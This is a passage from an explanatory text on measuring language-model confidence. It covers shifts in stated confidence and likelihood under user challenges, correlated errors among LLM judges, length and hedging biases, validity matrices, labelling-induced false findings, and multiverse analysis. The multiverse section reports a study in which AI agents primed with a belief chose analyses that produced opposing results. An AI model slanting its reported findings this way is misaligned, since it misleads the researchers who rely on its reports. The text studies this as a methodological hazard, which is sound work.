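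Tran also tested an objection that offered no alternative answer, much like "I don't think that's right" in the invented study. This objection turned 71 of the 200 answers from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right, and lowered stated confidence by 0.16.

The exact pattern in the table doesn't generalise across model families. With Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell after all four follow-ups on all six datasets, but no other model family showed this, and in Phi-4 stated confidence rose. In later tests on four other models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, likelihood still rose in three when the user asked again, while the average probe score fell in three.

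A claim about the probe also weakened. In all 24 combinations of model and dataset, the probe's score rose on answers that stayed wrong, but it had been trained on those same questions. On questions it had not seen, the rise replicated for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B but not for Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B or Phi-4.

The comparison of measures was exploratory. Tran had predicted that stated confidence would rise when a user pushed a wrong answer, but it fell by 0.17. Tran had also predicted that the probe would identify correct answers after such a challenge better than stated confidence would. The probe's advantage was 0.06, but the interval included 0.

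### One confidence or several?

Tran concludes that the measures "cannot both estimate a single latent conversational confidence" when they respond to different interventions and disagree on the same dialogue. The argument can be laid out in four steps:

1. If a measure estimates the model's underlying confidence, it rises when that confidence rises and falls when it falls.
2. A given follow-up moves the underlying confidence in only one direction.
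3. The same follow-up raises one measure and lowers another.
4. The two measures therefore can't both be estimates of the underlying confidence.

Step 2 is most plausible when the user just asks again. In that case, only 5 of the 200 answers changed from right to wrong and none changed from wrong to right, so the scores mostly apply to the same answers. After a challenge, many scores apply to a new answer, so a single direction is harder to define.

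Step 3 is true of the averages but less often of single dialogues. In a pilot run in which the user asked again, likelihood rose but stated confidence did not in 172 of 200 dialogues. Stated confidence fell in only 51 of those. In the other 121 it stayed the same, which could happen if confidence rose slightly and the model rounded its number.

The conclusion is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Even if two measures can't both estimate the same quantity, the model may still have a single underlying confidence, with one measure estimating it and the other being faulty.

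The best objection to step 1 is that each measure could reflect the same confidence plus its own contamination, which is the artifact term in the equation for a contrast. This fits Tran's explanation that stated confidence responds to the number of turns, while likelihood responds to how fluently the model repeats itself. Kim and Kang found that context alone can change an answer's token score, which makes such contamination likely. If adding a second turn always lowers stated confidence and raises likelihood, the two measures will change in opposite directions even if the underlying confidence stays the same.

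An objection that allowed any contamination in any condition could explain every possible result, so it would explain nothing. A stricter version gives each measure *j* one fixed shift, *s*ⱼ, for all second turns:

$$\text{change}_{j,m}=s_j+b_j\,\delta_m,$$

where δₘ is the effect of follow-up *m* on the underlying confidence and *b*ⱼ is positive. Subtracting the change after "asks again" from the other rows removes *s*ⱼ. The objection then predicts that all four measures will have the same sign within each row.

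| Follow-up, compared with asking again | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.005 |
| Challenges with a wrong answer | −0.07 | −0.12 | −0.18 | −0.265 |
| Challenges with the correct answer | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.02 | −0.010 |

All four measures fall when the user pushes a wrong answer, and the only remaining conflict is the probe's rise of 0.02. The opposite signs in Tran's table therefore come mainly from comparing first turns with second turns, and the averages give little reason to reject the idea that the model has a single confidence.

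The sizes of the changes fit a single underlying confidence less well. A challenge with a wrong answer lowers stated confidence about 1.4 times as much as a challenge with the correct one, but it lowers P(True) about 26 times as much. If each measure were the same underlying confidence scaled by a fixed multiplier, those ratios should be equal. The multipliers may not be fixed, though, and the average change in P(True) combines increases and decreases. When the user supplied the correct answer, P(True) rose by 0.148 on answers that became right and fell by 0.411 on answers that became wrong.

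Psychologists use state-trace analysis when they can't assume fixed multipliers. They plot the average of one measure against the average of another, with one point per condition. If both measures rise with a single hidden quantity, the points must lie on one rising curve, whatever its shape. *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* explains that points can fall off that curve when there are several underlying processes.

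For stated confidence and likelihood, Tran's four follow-ups lie on one rising curve, but adding the first turn breaks it. Four points are a weak test, and their order could change with new questions. A break isn't conclusive either, because it means either that there is more than one hidden quantity or that a measure doesn't always rise with the quantity behind it, according to *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement*. Several hidden quantities can also produce a single curve, according to *Multiple latent variables but functionally dependent output mappings*. But the method is stricter than looking for a condition that affects one measure and not another. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind* notes that such a difference is neither necessary nor sufficient for inferring more than one hidden quantity.

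Researchers could get more decisive evidence by testing the number of turns and repetition separately. They could insert an exchange about the weather before asking the model for its confidence again. If stated confidence falls by about as much as it did in Tran's dialogues, the number of turns probably explains the fall. They could also have the user mention the model's answer without endorsing it. If the answer's likelihood rises as before, repetition is the likely cause. If the measures still moved in opposite directions in several models after researchers had removed these effects, it would be hard to defend the idea that a model has a single confidence.

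Kumaran currently provides stronger support than Tran for the case that a model has several confidences. The part of stated confidence unrelated to token scores predicts whether a model later withholds its answer, which a quirk of a detector shouldn't do. To rule out a single mistaken estimate, researchers would need one intervention that changes stated confidence and abstention without changing the answer's probability, and another that does the reverse. The steering result in Gemma 4 is a step toward this.

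The invented study has the same weakness as Tran's table, because its neutral answers are first turns and its objection answers are second turns. The fall of 8 points and the rise of 0.03 might both have occurred without any objection. Re-scoring the 400 saved replies can't show whether the objection caused these changes. The researchers would have to generate 200 more replies, after the user says only "Please answer again", and compare them with the replies to the objection.

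## What it means when measures agree

Suppose the researchers in the invented study generate those extra replies. This time the word list, the stated confidence and the LLM judge all show lower confidence after an objection than after "Please answer again". It would be natural to treat this as strong evidence, for the following reasons:

1. All three detectors aim at the same property.
2. Their errors have different causes.
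3. If the objection had not lowered confidence, it would therefore be unlikely for all three to show a fall.
4. All three do show a fall, so the objection probably lowered confidence.

Philosophers of science call it a robustness argument when someone infers that a result is real because different methods agree on it. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) describes a case where such an argument failed. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists reported a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome, after seeing it with several ways of preparing samples and with both light and electron microscopes. Most scientists now think mesosomes were an artifact.

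If step 1 is false, the three falls support separate claims, each supported by only one measure. For example, the fall in the word-list measure might show that the wording became more hesitant, and the fall in stated confidence might show that the model became less ready to commit.

Step 2 can fail even when the detectors work in very different ways, because they can share an artifact, meaning that the term *g* in the equation for a contrast has the same sign for every detector. For example, an apology such as "I may have been unclear" could cause errors in a word list, a mapper and a judge. A shared extractor that picks out the wrong sentence would also affect all of them.

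### How correlated errors weaken the argument

Suppose each detector has an 80% chance of showing a fall if confidence really fell and a 20% chance if it didn't. One detector's fall is then four times as likely if the finding is true as if it is false. This ratio, the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence. Stegenga and Menon show that two ratios multiply if the detectors are independent once we know whether the finding is true:

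$$\frac{0.8\times0.8}{0.2\times0.2}=4\times4=16.$$

If the detectors' results have a correlation of φ instead, the chance that both show a fall is *p*² + φ*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is 0.8 or 0.2. The last column of the table gives the probability that the finding is true for someone who started at 50%.

| φ | Both show a fall if the finding is true | Both show a fall if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the finding |
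|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 16 | 94% |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 9.3 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 6 | 86% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 80% |

At a correlation of 1, the second detector adds no evidence. Stegenga and Menon point out that two pieces of evidence can be weaker together than either is alone. Suppose the two detectors always give false alarms together but never miss a real fall together. Both then show a fall 60% of the time if the finding is true and 20% of the time if it is false. That ratio of 3 is lower than the ratio for either detector alone.

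Correlated errors also reduce the value of a large panel of judges. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel's average error varies as much as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured ρ for ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, which had to pick the better of two responses. The correlation was 0.206, so the ten judges were worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.206) = 3.5 independent ones. With this correlation, no number of judges could be worth more than 1/0.206, or about five.

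Stronger judges made fewer errors, but their errors were more correlated. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they count as 1.4 independent judges. With so few errors, the 95% interval for the correlation is wide, from 0.42 to 0.68. Mixing companies didn't help much. Errors correlated at 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and at 0.40 between Google's Gemini models, but at only 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open one.

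Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine judges from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine gave the same label, they were right 90.9% of the time. If they had been independent, that figure would have been 99.99%.

Question difficulty explained little of the correlation between the judges' errors. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions of similar difficulty, the average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, whereas a correlation caused by difficulty would have remained. Some of the shared errors may be defensible, because the correct label was the majority vote of 100 people, who often disagreed.

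Treating correlated scores as independent can also make a result look significant when it isn't. Hossain and colleagues compared a test that counted every judge's vote separately with one that counted each question once. In 28% of resampled panels for one category of questions, only the first test found a significant difference. In two other categories, this happened in at most 2% of panels. If four judges scored the invented study, it would still have 200 paired observations, not 800.

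### Response length as a shared cause

A confidence score can also share a cause of error with the labels researchers use to test it. Those labels usually come from a program that marks answers right or wrong. If reply length affects both the score and the program's marks, the two can agree even when neither is accurate. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, found that this distorts common benchmarks.

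Like sequence likelihood, ROUGE-L, a common measure of correctness, penalises length. It finds the longest series of words that the reply and the reference answer share in the same order. Precision is that series' share of the reply, recall is its share of the reference, and F1 combines the two. If the reference is "Canberra", the reply "Canberra" gets an F1 of 1. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has a precision of 1/6 and a recall of 1, so

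$$F_1=\frac{2\times\frac16\times1}{\frac16+1}=0.29.$$

At the common cutoff of 0.5, the longer reply counts as wrong. Its sequence likelihood is probably lower too, so the confidence score appears to detect an error the model didn't make.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence methods against seven measures of correctness, using four models with about 7 billion parameters and four sets of questions. The ranking of the confidence methods changed with the measure of correctness. Counting the tokens or characters in a reply worked about as well as some real confidence methods when correctness was measured by shared words or the similarity of text embeddings. When LLMs judged correctness, these counts ranked last.

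The researchers also had four people rate each of 450 answers. An LLM judge and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check factual consistency, agreed most closely with the human ratings and were least affected by answer length. ROUGE-L recall came next. It doesn't penalise long answers, but a model could score well on it by listing several possible answers. These three measures ranked the confidence methods more consistently than the others.

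Not every labelling error changes a ranking. Let *u* be the share of "right" labels that are correct and *v* the share of "wrong" labels that are correct. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the confidence score, the equation that Santilli and colleagues derive simplifies to

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}}=0.5+(u+v-1)(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}}-0.5).$$

With *u* = *v* = 0.9, true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.74 and 0.66, so the better method still ranks higher. But if the errors are related to the score, each method's AUROC is biased differently, and the order can change.

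*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) shows how a researcher could make an uncertainty estimation method look better by choosing a favourable measure of correctness. Perplexity, the inverse of the length-normalised likelihood, was among the three best methods in 12.5% of cases when correctness was averaged over several LLM judges, but in 44.4% when the most favourable measure was picked.

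They recommend averaging the AUROC over several judges and prompts, or using tasks such as coding and maths, where a program can check the answer exactly. But averaging can't remove an error that all the judges share. Answer length alone was still among the three best methods in 31% of cases, which could reflect a shared bias or a real tendency for longer answers to be wrong.

Dividing by length doesn't always solve the problem either. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, found that sequence likelihood made longer outputs look less certain, while perplexity, which is normalized by length, made them look more certain. Their remedy, which can be applied to saved scores, is to fit a line that predicts the score from the output's length, then subtract the prediction from the actual score.

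Removing the whole trend with length makes sense for translation, where quality hardly varied with length. In school maths, longer solutions were wrong more often, so removing the whole trend would discard useful information. For such tasks, the method adds back the part of the trend that reflects quality, which requires some labelled answers.

Length bias isn't universal. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) examined a dataset whose replies varied widely in length. For one model, the hallucination rate rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth of replies to 0.85 in the longest, but the uncertainty scores had no consistent relationship with length.

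### LLM judges and hedged answers

LLM judges may be less sensitive to length, but hedging can affect their judgements. In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, a student workshop paper from the ACL conference, Datta and Baitalik (2026) tested whether GPT-4o-mini penalises hedged answers. They wrote assertive and hedged versions of right and wrong answers in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. They also gave the judge a reference answer.

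In a pilot with five questions, the judge accepted 95% of correct assertive answers but only 60% of correct hedged ones. Datta and Baitalik read the errors and found that some templates were unnatural or ambiguous, especially in Hindi. After they rewrote the templates and expanded the test to 320 questions, the judge accepted 99.84% of correct assertive answers and 99.92% of correct hedged ones.

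They conclude that the templates largely caused the pilot's effect. This is plausible, but they changed the questions as well as the templates. Running the old templates on all 320 questions would separate the two explanations. The final test was also so easy that a small bias against hedging would have been hard to detect.

A preference for assertive wording remained when the judge compared two answers. The table gives the results for 1,280 pairs of each kind.

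| Pair | Judge prefers assertive | Judge prefers hedged | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers right | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both answers wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged answer right, assertive answer wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

The judge almost never chose a wrong answer over a correct one because of style, but it used style to choose between two correct answers, even though it could have declared a tie. Datta and Baitalik suggest that the judge may have preferred assertive answers because they looked more like the short reference answers. They tested only one judge with one prompt, so other judges may behave differently.

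A judge's preference for assertive answers could make its confidence scores agree with its correctness labels even when assertiveness doesn't predict correctness. Suppose a model gives 100 assertive and 100 hedged answers, and 60 of each are right. Assertiveness then predicts correctness no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.5. If a judge marks 70 of the assertive answers and 50 of the hedged ones as right, the AUROC against its labels is 0.60. Decisiveness scores from a second judge would then appear to be a working measure of confidence.

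The problem would be much worse if a researcher labelled the winner of each pair as right and the loser as wrong. In the 1,276 pairs where both answers were right and the judge picked one, the assertive answer always won. A decisiveness score that separated the two styles would therefore have an AUROC of 1 on these pairs. Labelling each answer separately against a reference seems much safer, at least for short factual questions.

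In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) may have found a case of misleading agreement. The models filled in a questionnaire about their own behaviour, and people and LLM judges rated their actual replies. For responsiveness, which covers adapting to users and engaging with them, the models' self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Adjusting for length, formatting and exclamation marks didn't weaken the correlation with the LLM judges' ratings.

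A researcher who used only LLM judges would therefore have concluded that the self-reports were fairly accurate. But the evidence that the models and judges share a bias is weak, because the gap appeared on one of five traits, with a p-value of 0.042 that was not corrected for multiple tests.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Two measures can agree because of something other than the trait they are supposed to measure. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, the psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959) treat every score as reflecting both a trait and the method used to measure it. To separate the two, they measure several traits with several methods and correlate all the scores.

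Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring the same trait agree, and discriminant validity means that measures of different traits don't agree too closely. In one of Campbell and Fiske's examples, children's ratings of their classmates' courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their honesty ratings, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings seem to have reflected a general impression of each child more than courtesy.

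Suppose the researchers in the invented study measure both confidence and politeness, each with a word list and an LLM judge. The politeness list includes words such as "sorry" and "thanks". The table gives invented correlations across the 200 replies that followed an objection.

| | Confidence, list | Politeness, list | Confidence, judge | Politeness, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, list | (0.80) | | | |
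| Politeness, list | −0.55 | (0.75) | | |
| Confidence, judge | 0.45 | −0.40 | (0.85) | |
| Politeness, judge | −0.50 | 0.70 | −0.35 | (0.90) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities. Comparing two halves of the same list might give the reliability for the lists, and comparing two wordings of the prompt might give it for the judge. The researchers use replies from only one condition because an objection could make replies both more polite and less confident, which would create a correlation if they pooled the conditions.

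Campbell and Fiske first require the two methods to agree on each trait. This agreement should then be stronger than any correlation between different traits, whether those traits are measured by the same method or different ones. Because politeness and confidence correlate negatively here, the comparison uses absolute values.

| Requirement | Confidence | Politeness |
|---|---|---|
| The methods agree on the trait | Yes, 0.45 | Yes, 0.70 |
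| They agree more than different traits do across methods (0.50 and 0.40) | Not for the list | Yes |
| They agree more than different traits do within a method (0.55 for the list, 0.35 for the judge) | Not for the list | Yes |

Campbell and Fiske also look for the same pattern of relationships between traits in every part of the matrix. With only two traits, this just means checking that politeness and confidence are always negatively correlated, and they are.

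The list's confidence score correlates more strongly with politeness (−0.50) than with the judge's confidence score (0.45), probably because apologies contain words like "may". A researcher who looked only at the 0.45 would have missed this. Polite replies might really be less confident, so the negative correlations aren't necessarily errors. If masking apologies weakens the list's correlation with politeness but barely changes its correlation with the judge's score, the apologies were probably distorting the list's score.

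Some researchers set a minimum for the difference between the two kinds of correlation. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) required correlations between measures of the same trait to exceed correlations with other traits by an average of at least 0.40. In the invented matrix, the list's confidence score has a correlation with the judge's confidence score that is 0.05 lower than its correlation with the judge's politeness score. For the list's politeness score, the same-trait correlation is 0.30 higher than the other-trait correlation. The average difference is 0.125, which is below the minimum.

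Methods can agree on a trait almost every time and still often fail these stricter requirements. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) ran 360 tests on personality scores for simulated users. The methods agreed significantly in 99% of the tests, but only 68% of the tests passed all three requirements in the table.

Low correlations between different traits are good evidence that two methods separate those traits only if the methods agree on the same trait. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared psychological profiles from SEANCE, which uses word lists, with profiles from LangExtract, which uses a language model. The average correlation for the same trait was 0.06. The paper interprets similarly low correlations between different traits as a sign that both methods separate the traits. But a same-trait correlation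 of 0.06 is little evidence that the two methods measure the same traits.

Two confidence measures could also correlate across models just because both change with model size. Similarly, Kearns points out that larger models tend to do better on most benchmarks, so scores can correlate even when the benchmarks test different abilities. Comparing replies from a single model avoids this problem.

### Checks that need only saved text

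Researchers can look for shared errors without generating new replies by editing the saved ones and re-scoring them. Adding "I think" to the sentence that states the answer should lower a confidence score, and deleting a hedge should raise it. These edits are positive controls, changes that a working detector should respond to. If the same edit moves the score by 0.12 in neutral replies but only 0.04 in replies after an objection, the detector's sensitivity differs between the conditions.

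A negative control is a change that shouldn't affect the score. For example, the researchers could add "I'm sorry, I may have been unclear" to neutral replies without changing the answer. Suppose this lowers the judge's score by 0.10 on average, and 40 of the 200 replies after an objection contain a similar apology. The apologies would then lower the average score after an objection by 40/200 × 0.10 = 0.02, which equals the full drop in the judge's scores reported earlier.

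The researchers should read the edited replies before trusting either control, because a detector may react to awkward wording, as GPT-4o-mini may have done in Datta and Baitalik's pilot. These edits work for word lists, mappers and judges, but token scores would require a new scoring pass.

Matching replies on length can test another shared cause. After the researchers masked apologies, the share of hedged replies rose from 22% to 27%. Suppose they divide those replies by length:

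| | Neutral: hedged | After objection: hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Short replies | 24 of 150 (16%) | 17 of 108 (16%) |
| Long replies | 20 of 50 (40%) | 37 of 92 (40%) |
| All replies | 44 of 200 (22%) | 54 of 200 (27%) |

Hedging is equally common in both conditions among replies of similar length, so the rise in hedging comes entirely from the larger number of long replies. The rise could still reflect a real drop in confidence. A less confident model may write longer replies because it is explaining its doubts, and matching on length would then hide the effect.

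Shuffling the condition labels shows how often the detectors would agree by chance. For each question, the researchers toss a coin to decide whether to swap the labels "neutral" and "objection". They keep all the detectors' scores for each reply together, recalculate the contrasts, and repeat this thousands of times. Three independent detectors would all show a fall in about one shuffle in eight. If their changes correlate at 0.5 and are roughly normally distributed, the proportion rises to about one in four.

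However, shuffling can't distinguish an artifact from a real effect. If apologies occur mainly after objections, the contrast the apologies produce will also stand out from the shuffled results.

If the researchers kept the model's first answers from the objection condition, they can also compare the scores of those answers with the scores of the neutral answers. The model gave its first answers before the user objected, so any difference beyond chance points to a problem with the data or the scoring.

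To test whether tone affects the judge, researchers could show it each question with the saved reply and ask how difficult the question is. Both conditions use the same 200 questions, so the average difficulty rating should be the same. If the judge rates the questions as harder when the reply is apologetic, the apologies may be affecting its confidence scores too.

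## From several scores to one verdict

A researcher who re-scores one set of saved replies can end up with a dozen comparisons, and choosing which to report after seeing them all makes false findings more likely. Suppose an objection has no effect on confidence, and each detector has a 5% chance of showing a significant change by luck. A researcher who tries ten independent detectors then has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one such change.

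Artifacts are a bigger danger than luck, because they don't shrink as the number of replies grows. Suppose a third of the available detectors have an artifact that lowers scores after an objection. A researcher who picks six at random has a 1 − (2/3)⁶ ≈ 91% chance of including at least one of them. With enough replies, that detector's interval will exclude 0. If another third have an artifact that raises scores, the researcher could report the opposite just as easily.

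Readers usually can't spot this kind of selection in the final paper. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had AI agents analyse data on four disputed questions, including whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. They gave each agent a short statement of belief, had it fit 100 statistical models and let it choose one to report. Agents with opposing beliefs reported opposing results on immigration, even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real effect. Yet 137 of the 160 reports across the four questions passed an AI review for major errors. Human reviewers with PhD-level training passed 31 of a sample of 40 by majority vote, although they often disagreed with one another.

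### Wrong conclusions from a model's labels

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often the choice of labelling model and prompt leads to a wrong conclusion. They call this "LLM hacking", whether deliberate or accidental. Their subject is social science, but a study of hedging has the same design, in which a model labels texts and researchers compare how common a label is in two groups.

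They collected 37 labelling tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence from a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. From these they built 2,361 hypotheses, for instance that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. Eighteen models labelled the texts, with five to seven prompts per task. For each hypothesis, the researchers tested for a difference between the groups, once with human labels and once with each set of model labels. They counted three kinds of error: inventing a significant difference that the human labels didn't show, missing one that they did show, and reversing its direction. The overall risk is

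$$\text{risk}=\frac{\text{invented}+\text{missed}+\text{reversed}}{2},$$

where the first rate covers hypotheses with no difference in the human labels and the other two cover hypotheses with one. Dividing by 2 gives both groups of hypotheses equal weight.

| Source of labels | Invented | Missed | Reversed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.258 | 0.591 | 0.157 | 0.503 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.257 | 0.324 | 0.050 | 0.316 |
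| GPT-4o | 0.263 | 0.317 | 0.043 | 0.312 |
| Random labels | 0.080 | 0.930 | 0.043 | 0.526 |

The risk ranged from 31% for the best models to 50% for the smallest, which did little better than random labels. The larger Llama model missed far fewer real differences than the smaller one, but it reported false ones at almost the same rate. A more capable judge may therefore not protect a researcher from artifacts.

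Some of these errors are mild. If a difference has a p-value of 0.04 with human labels and 0.06 with model labels, it counts as missed, although the two results are almost the same. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold, but they were also frequent far from it.

Accurate labels didn't prevent wrong conclusions either. On one task with 489 essays, some combinations of model and prompt had a weighted F1 score of 93% and a risk of 50%. (Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the categories, with more weight on common ones.) A labeller that never assigns the rare category could produce both figures. If 5% of the essays belong to that category, the labeller's weighted F1 is 93%. It misses every real difference and reports no false ones, so its risk is (0 + 1 + 0)/2 = 50%.

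By choosing the model and prompt, a researcher could nearly always create or hide a significant difference. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. Where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. With only the seven best models, a researcher could still create a false difference in 69.7% of cases and hide a real one in 68.1%.

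Baumann and colleagues tested 21 remedies, all of which require some human labels. People labelled texts that were selected at random, by the model's low stated confidence, or by a prediction of where the model would be wrong. The researchers then analysed the human labels alone, mixed them with model labels, or mixed them and applied a statistical correction. For the mixtures, they also compared choosing the labelling model at random, always using GPT-4o, and using whichever model did best on the human-labelled texts.

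Mixing human and model labels without a correction still produced false differences in 30% to 38% of cases. Using 100 human labels alone reduced this to about 10%. The corrections, including Egami and colleagues' method, could bring it close to the intended 5%, but they raised the rate of missed or reversed differences by up to 60 percentage points. Using 1,000 human labels and no model labels gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%. Choosing the best labelling model instead of GPT-4o reduced the risk by only about 4 points.

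Baumann and colleagues also recommend that researchers choose their models and prompts in advance and report the results from all of them. This makes selective reporting harder, but it leaves the reader with many results to interpret.

### Running every defensible analysis

Multiverse analysis is a systematic way to produce and examine such a set of results. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, describe four steps:

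1. List the decisions that researchers could have made differently.
2. Find the defensible options for each decision.
3. Combine the options and remove combinations that make no sense.
4. Run the analysis for every combination that remains.

Each combination of options is a specification. A specification curve plots the estimates from smallest to largest, above a panel showing which options produced each one. If the estimates at one end of the curve all share an option, that choice probably explains much of the spread.

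Linde and colleagues used this method to recheck a study of whether schoolchildren spend time with classmates who are about as helpful as they are. Only 47 of 324 specifications gave a 95% interval that excluded 0 in the direction of the original result. The most important choice was how to measure the difference between two children's helpfulness scores. Of those 47 specifications, 41 were among the 162 that used the absolute difference, and 6 were among the 162 that used the squared difference.

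The estimates were also much smaller with the squared difference, at least partly because of the units. On a scale from 0 to 100, squaring turns a gap of 10 points into 100, so the estimated effect per unit shrinks. A curve that combines detectors has the same problem unless researchers first put the scores on a common scale.

A multiverse can also reveal failures that a single analysis would leave out. Linde and colleagues rechecked a study of German politicians' language with several other classifiers. One language model gave no usable label for more than half of the texts, and the failures were spread unevenly across the parties the study compared. Dropping those texts could therefore have changed the result.

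Specification curves become hard to read when there are many decisions. Linde, Sun and Chan (2026), in *IPMAN*, propose a tree that repeatedly splits the estimates by whichever option most reduces the spread within the resulting groups. The share of the spread that a set of groups explains is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_g\sum_{i\in g}(x_i-\bar x_g)^2}{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2},$$

where *x*ᵢ is an estimate, *x̄*_g is the average of its group and *x̄* is the average of all the estimates.

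### A curve for the invented study

Suppose the researchers in the invented study use three detectors: stated confidence, the token score and the hedge list that masks apologies. They run each detector with and without a correction for reply length. They also need a rule for replies with no readable confidence number. Earlier, the parser could read every reply. Suppose now that 10 of the 200 replies after an objection have no readable number, and that stated confidence falls by 8 points on the other 190 questions.

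One rule drops the 10 questions, which leaves an average fall of 8 points across the other 190. The other rule fills in 50 as the reply to each of the 10. With a neutral average of 88, each filled-in reply counts as a fall of 38 points, so the average fall becomes (190 × 8 + 10 × 38)/200 = 9.5 points.

Three detectors, two length options and two parsing rules make 12 specifications. The parsing rule affects only stated confidence, so the 12 specifications give only eight different estimates. To compare them, the researchers divide each average change by the standard deviation of the changes across questions. They reverse the sign for hedging, so a negative value always means less confidence.

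| Detector | Corrected for length? | Missing numbers | Change | Standardised change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | no | fill in 50 | −9.5 points | −0.42 |
| Stated confidence | yes | fill in 50 | −8.5 points | −0.38 |
| Stated confidence | no | drop | −8 points | −0.36 |
| Stated confidence | yes | drop | −7 points | −0.32 |
| Masked hedge list | no | – | +5 points of hedging | −0.11 |
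| Masked hedge list | yes | – | 0 | 0.00 |
| Token score | yes | – | +0.02 | +0.14 |
| Token score | no | – | +0.03 | +0.21 |

Grouping the eight estimates by detector gives an *R*² of 0.97, so the choice of detector explains almost all of the spread. The length correction and the parsing rule hardly matter by comparison.

Confidence falls in 6 of the 12 specifications, or in 5 of the 8 different estimates. Neither fraction is the probability that confidence fell. If the researchers added two more rules for missing numbers, they would probably get four more estimates of a fall in stated confidence. The share of different estimates showing a fall would then rise from 5 of 8 to 9 of 12, without any new evidence from the other detectors.

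### What belongs on one curve

Critics of multiverse analysis object that it gives good and bad analyses equal weight. In 2025, the political scientists Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran 3.6 billion specifications and concluded that research in their field was fragile. Auspurg replied that many of the specifications were unjustified. Linde, Sun and Chan recount that the estimates became more stable once most of the unjustified ones were removed.

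Removing bad specifications doesn't always make a fragile finding robust. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) revisits three well-known multiverse analyses and keeps only the specifications that fit an explicit set of causal assumptions. One finding still looks fragile. In another case, the instability came from specifications the assumptions rule out, and in the third, the restriction reverses the verdict of fragility.

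The specifications may also measure different things. Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026), in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, require all specifications to estimate the same quantity, or at least comparable ones. Otherwise, the results may spread out because the specifications estimate different quantities, not because the value of any one quantity is uncertain. The curve for the invented study has this problem, because a stated number, a token probability and a hedge may reflect different properties.

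A curve that mixes different quantities may still be useful, depending on its purpose. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman (2026), in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, distinguish between using a multiverse to criticise a study, to persuade readers and to draw conclusions about the world. A critic can include analyses of different quantities if researchers might plausibly have reported any of them. The mixed curve is good evidence that someone could have published either "confidence falls" or "confidence rises" from the same replies, but poor evidence about which is true.

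Rohrer and colleagues also warn of an "illusion of probability", in which readers assume that the most common result in a multiverse is the most likely to be correct. A result that comes from only one justified specification could still be correct, even if hundreds of others give a different one.

The same caution applies to the m-value, which Miao and colleagues propose as a test for selective reporting. It is the probability that another plausible analysis would produce a claim at least as extreme as the published one. They estimate it by having AI agents try many analyses. In a project where 42 human teams analysed the same immigration data, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell in the most extreme 5%. A low m-value suggests that a result is unusual, but the analysis that produced it can still be right.

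A better approach is to set conditions that a detector must meet to be included, and to draw a separate curve for each property. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) sorts options by whether they are equivalent. Equivalent options belong on the same curve. If one option is clearly better, researchers should drop the worse one, and if they don't know whether two options are equivalent, they should analyse them separately. For example, two equally accurate judge prompts could share a curve, while the masked hedge list should replace the original if hand labels confirm that the masked version is more accurate.

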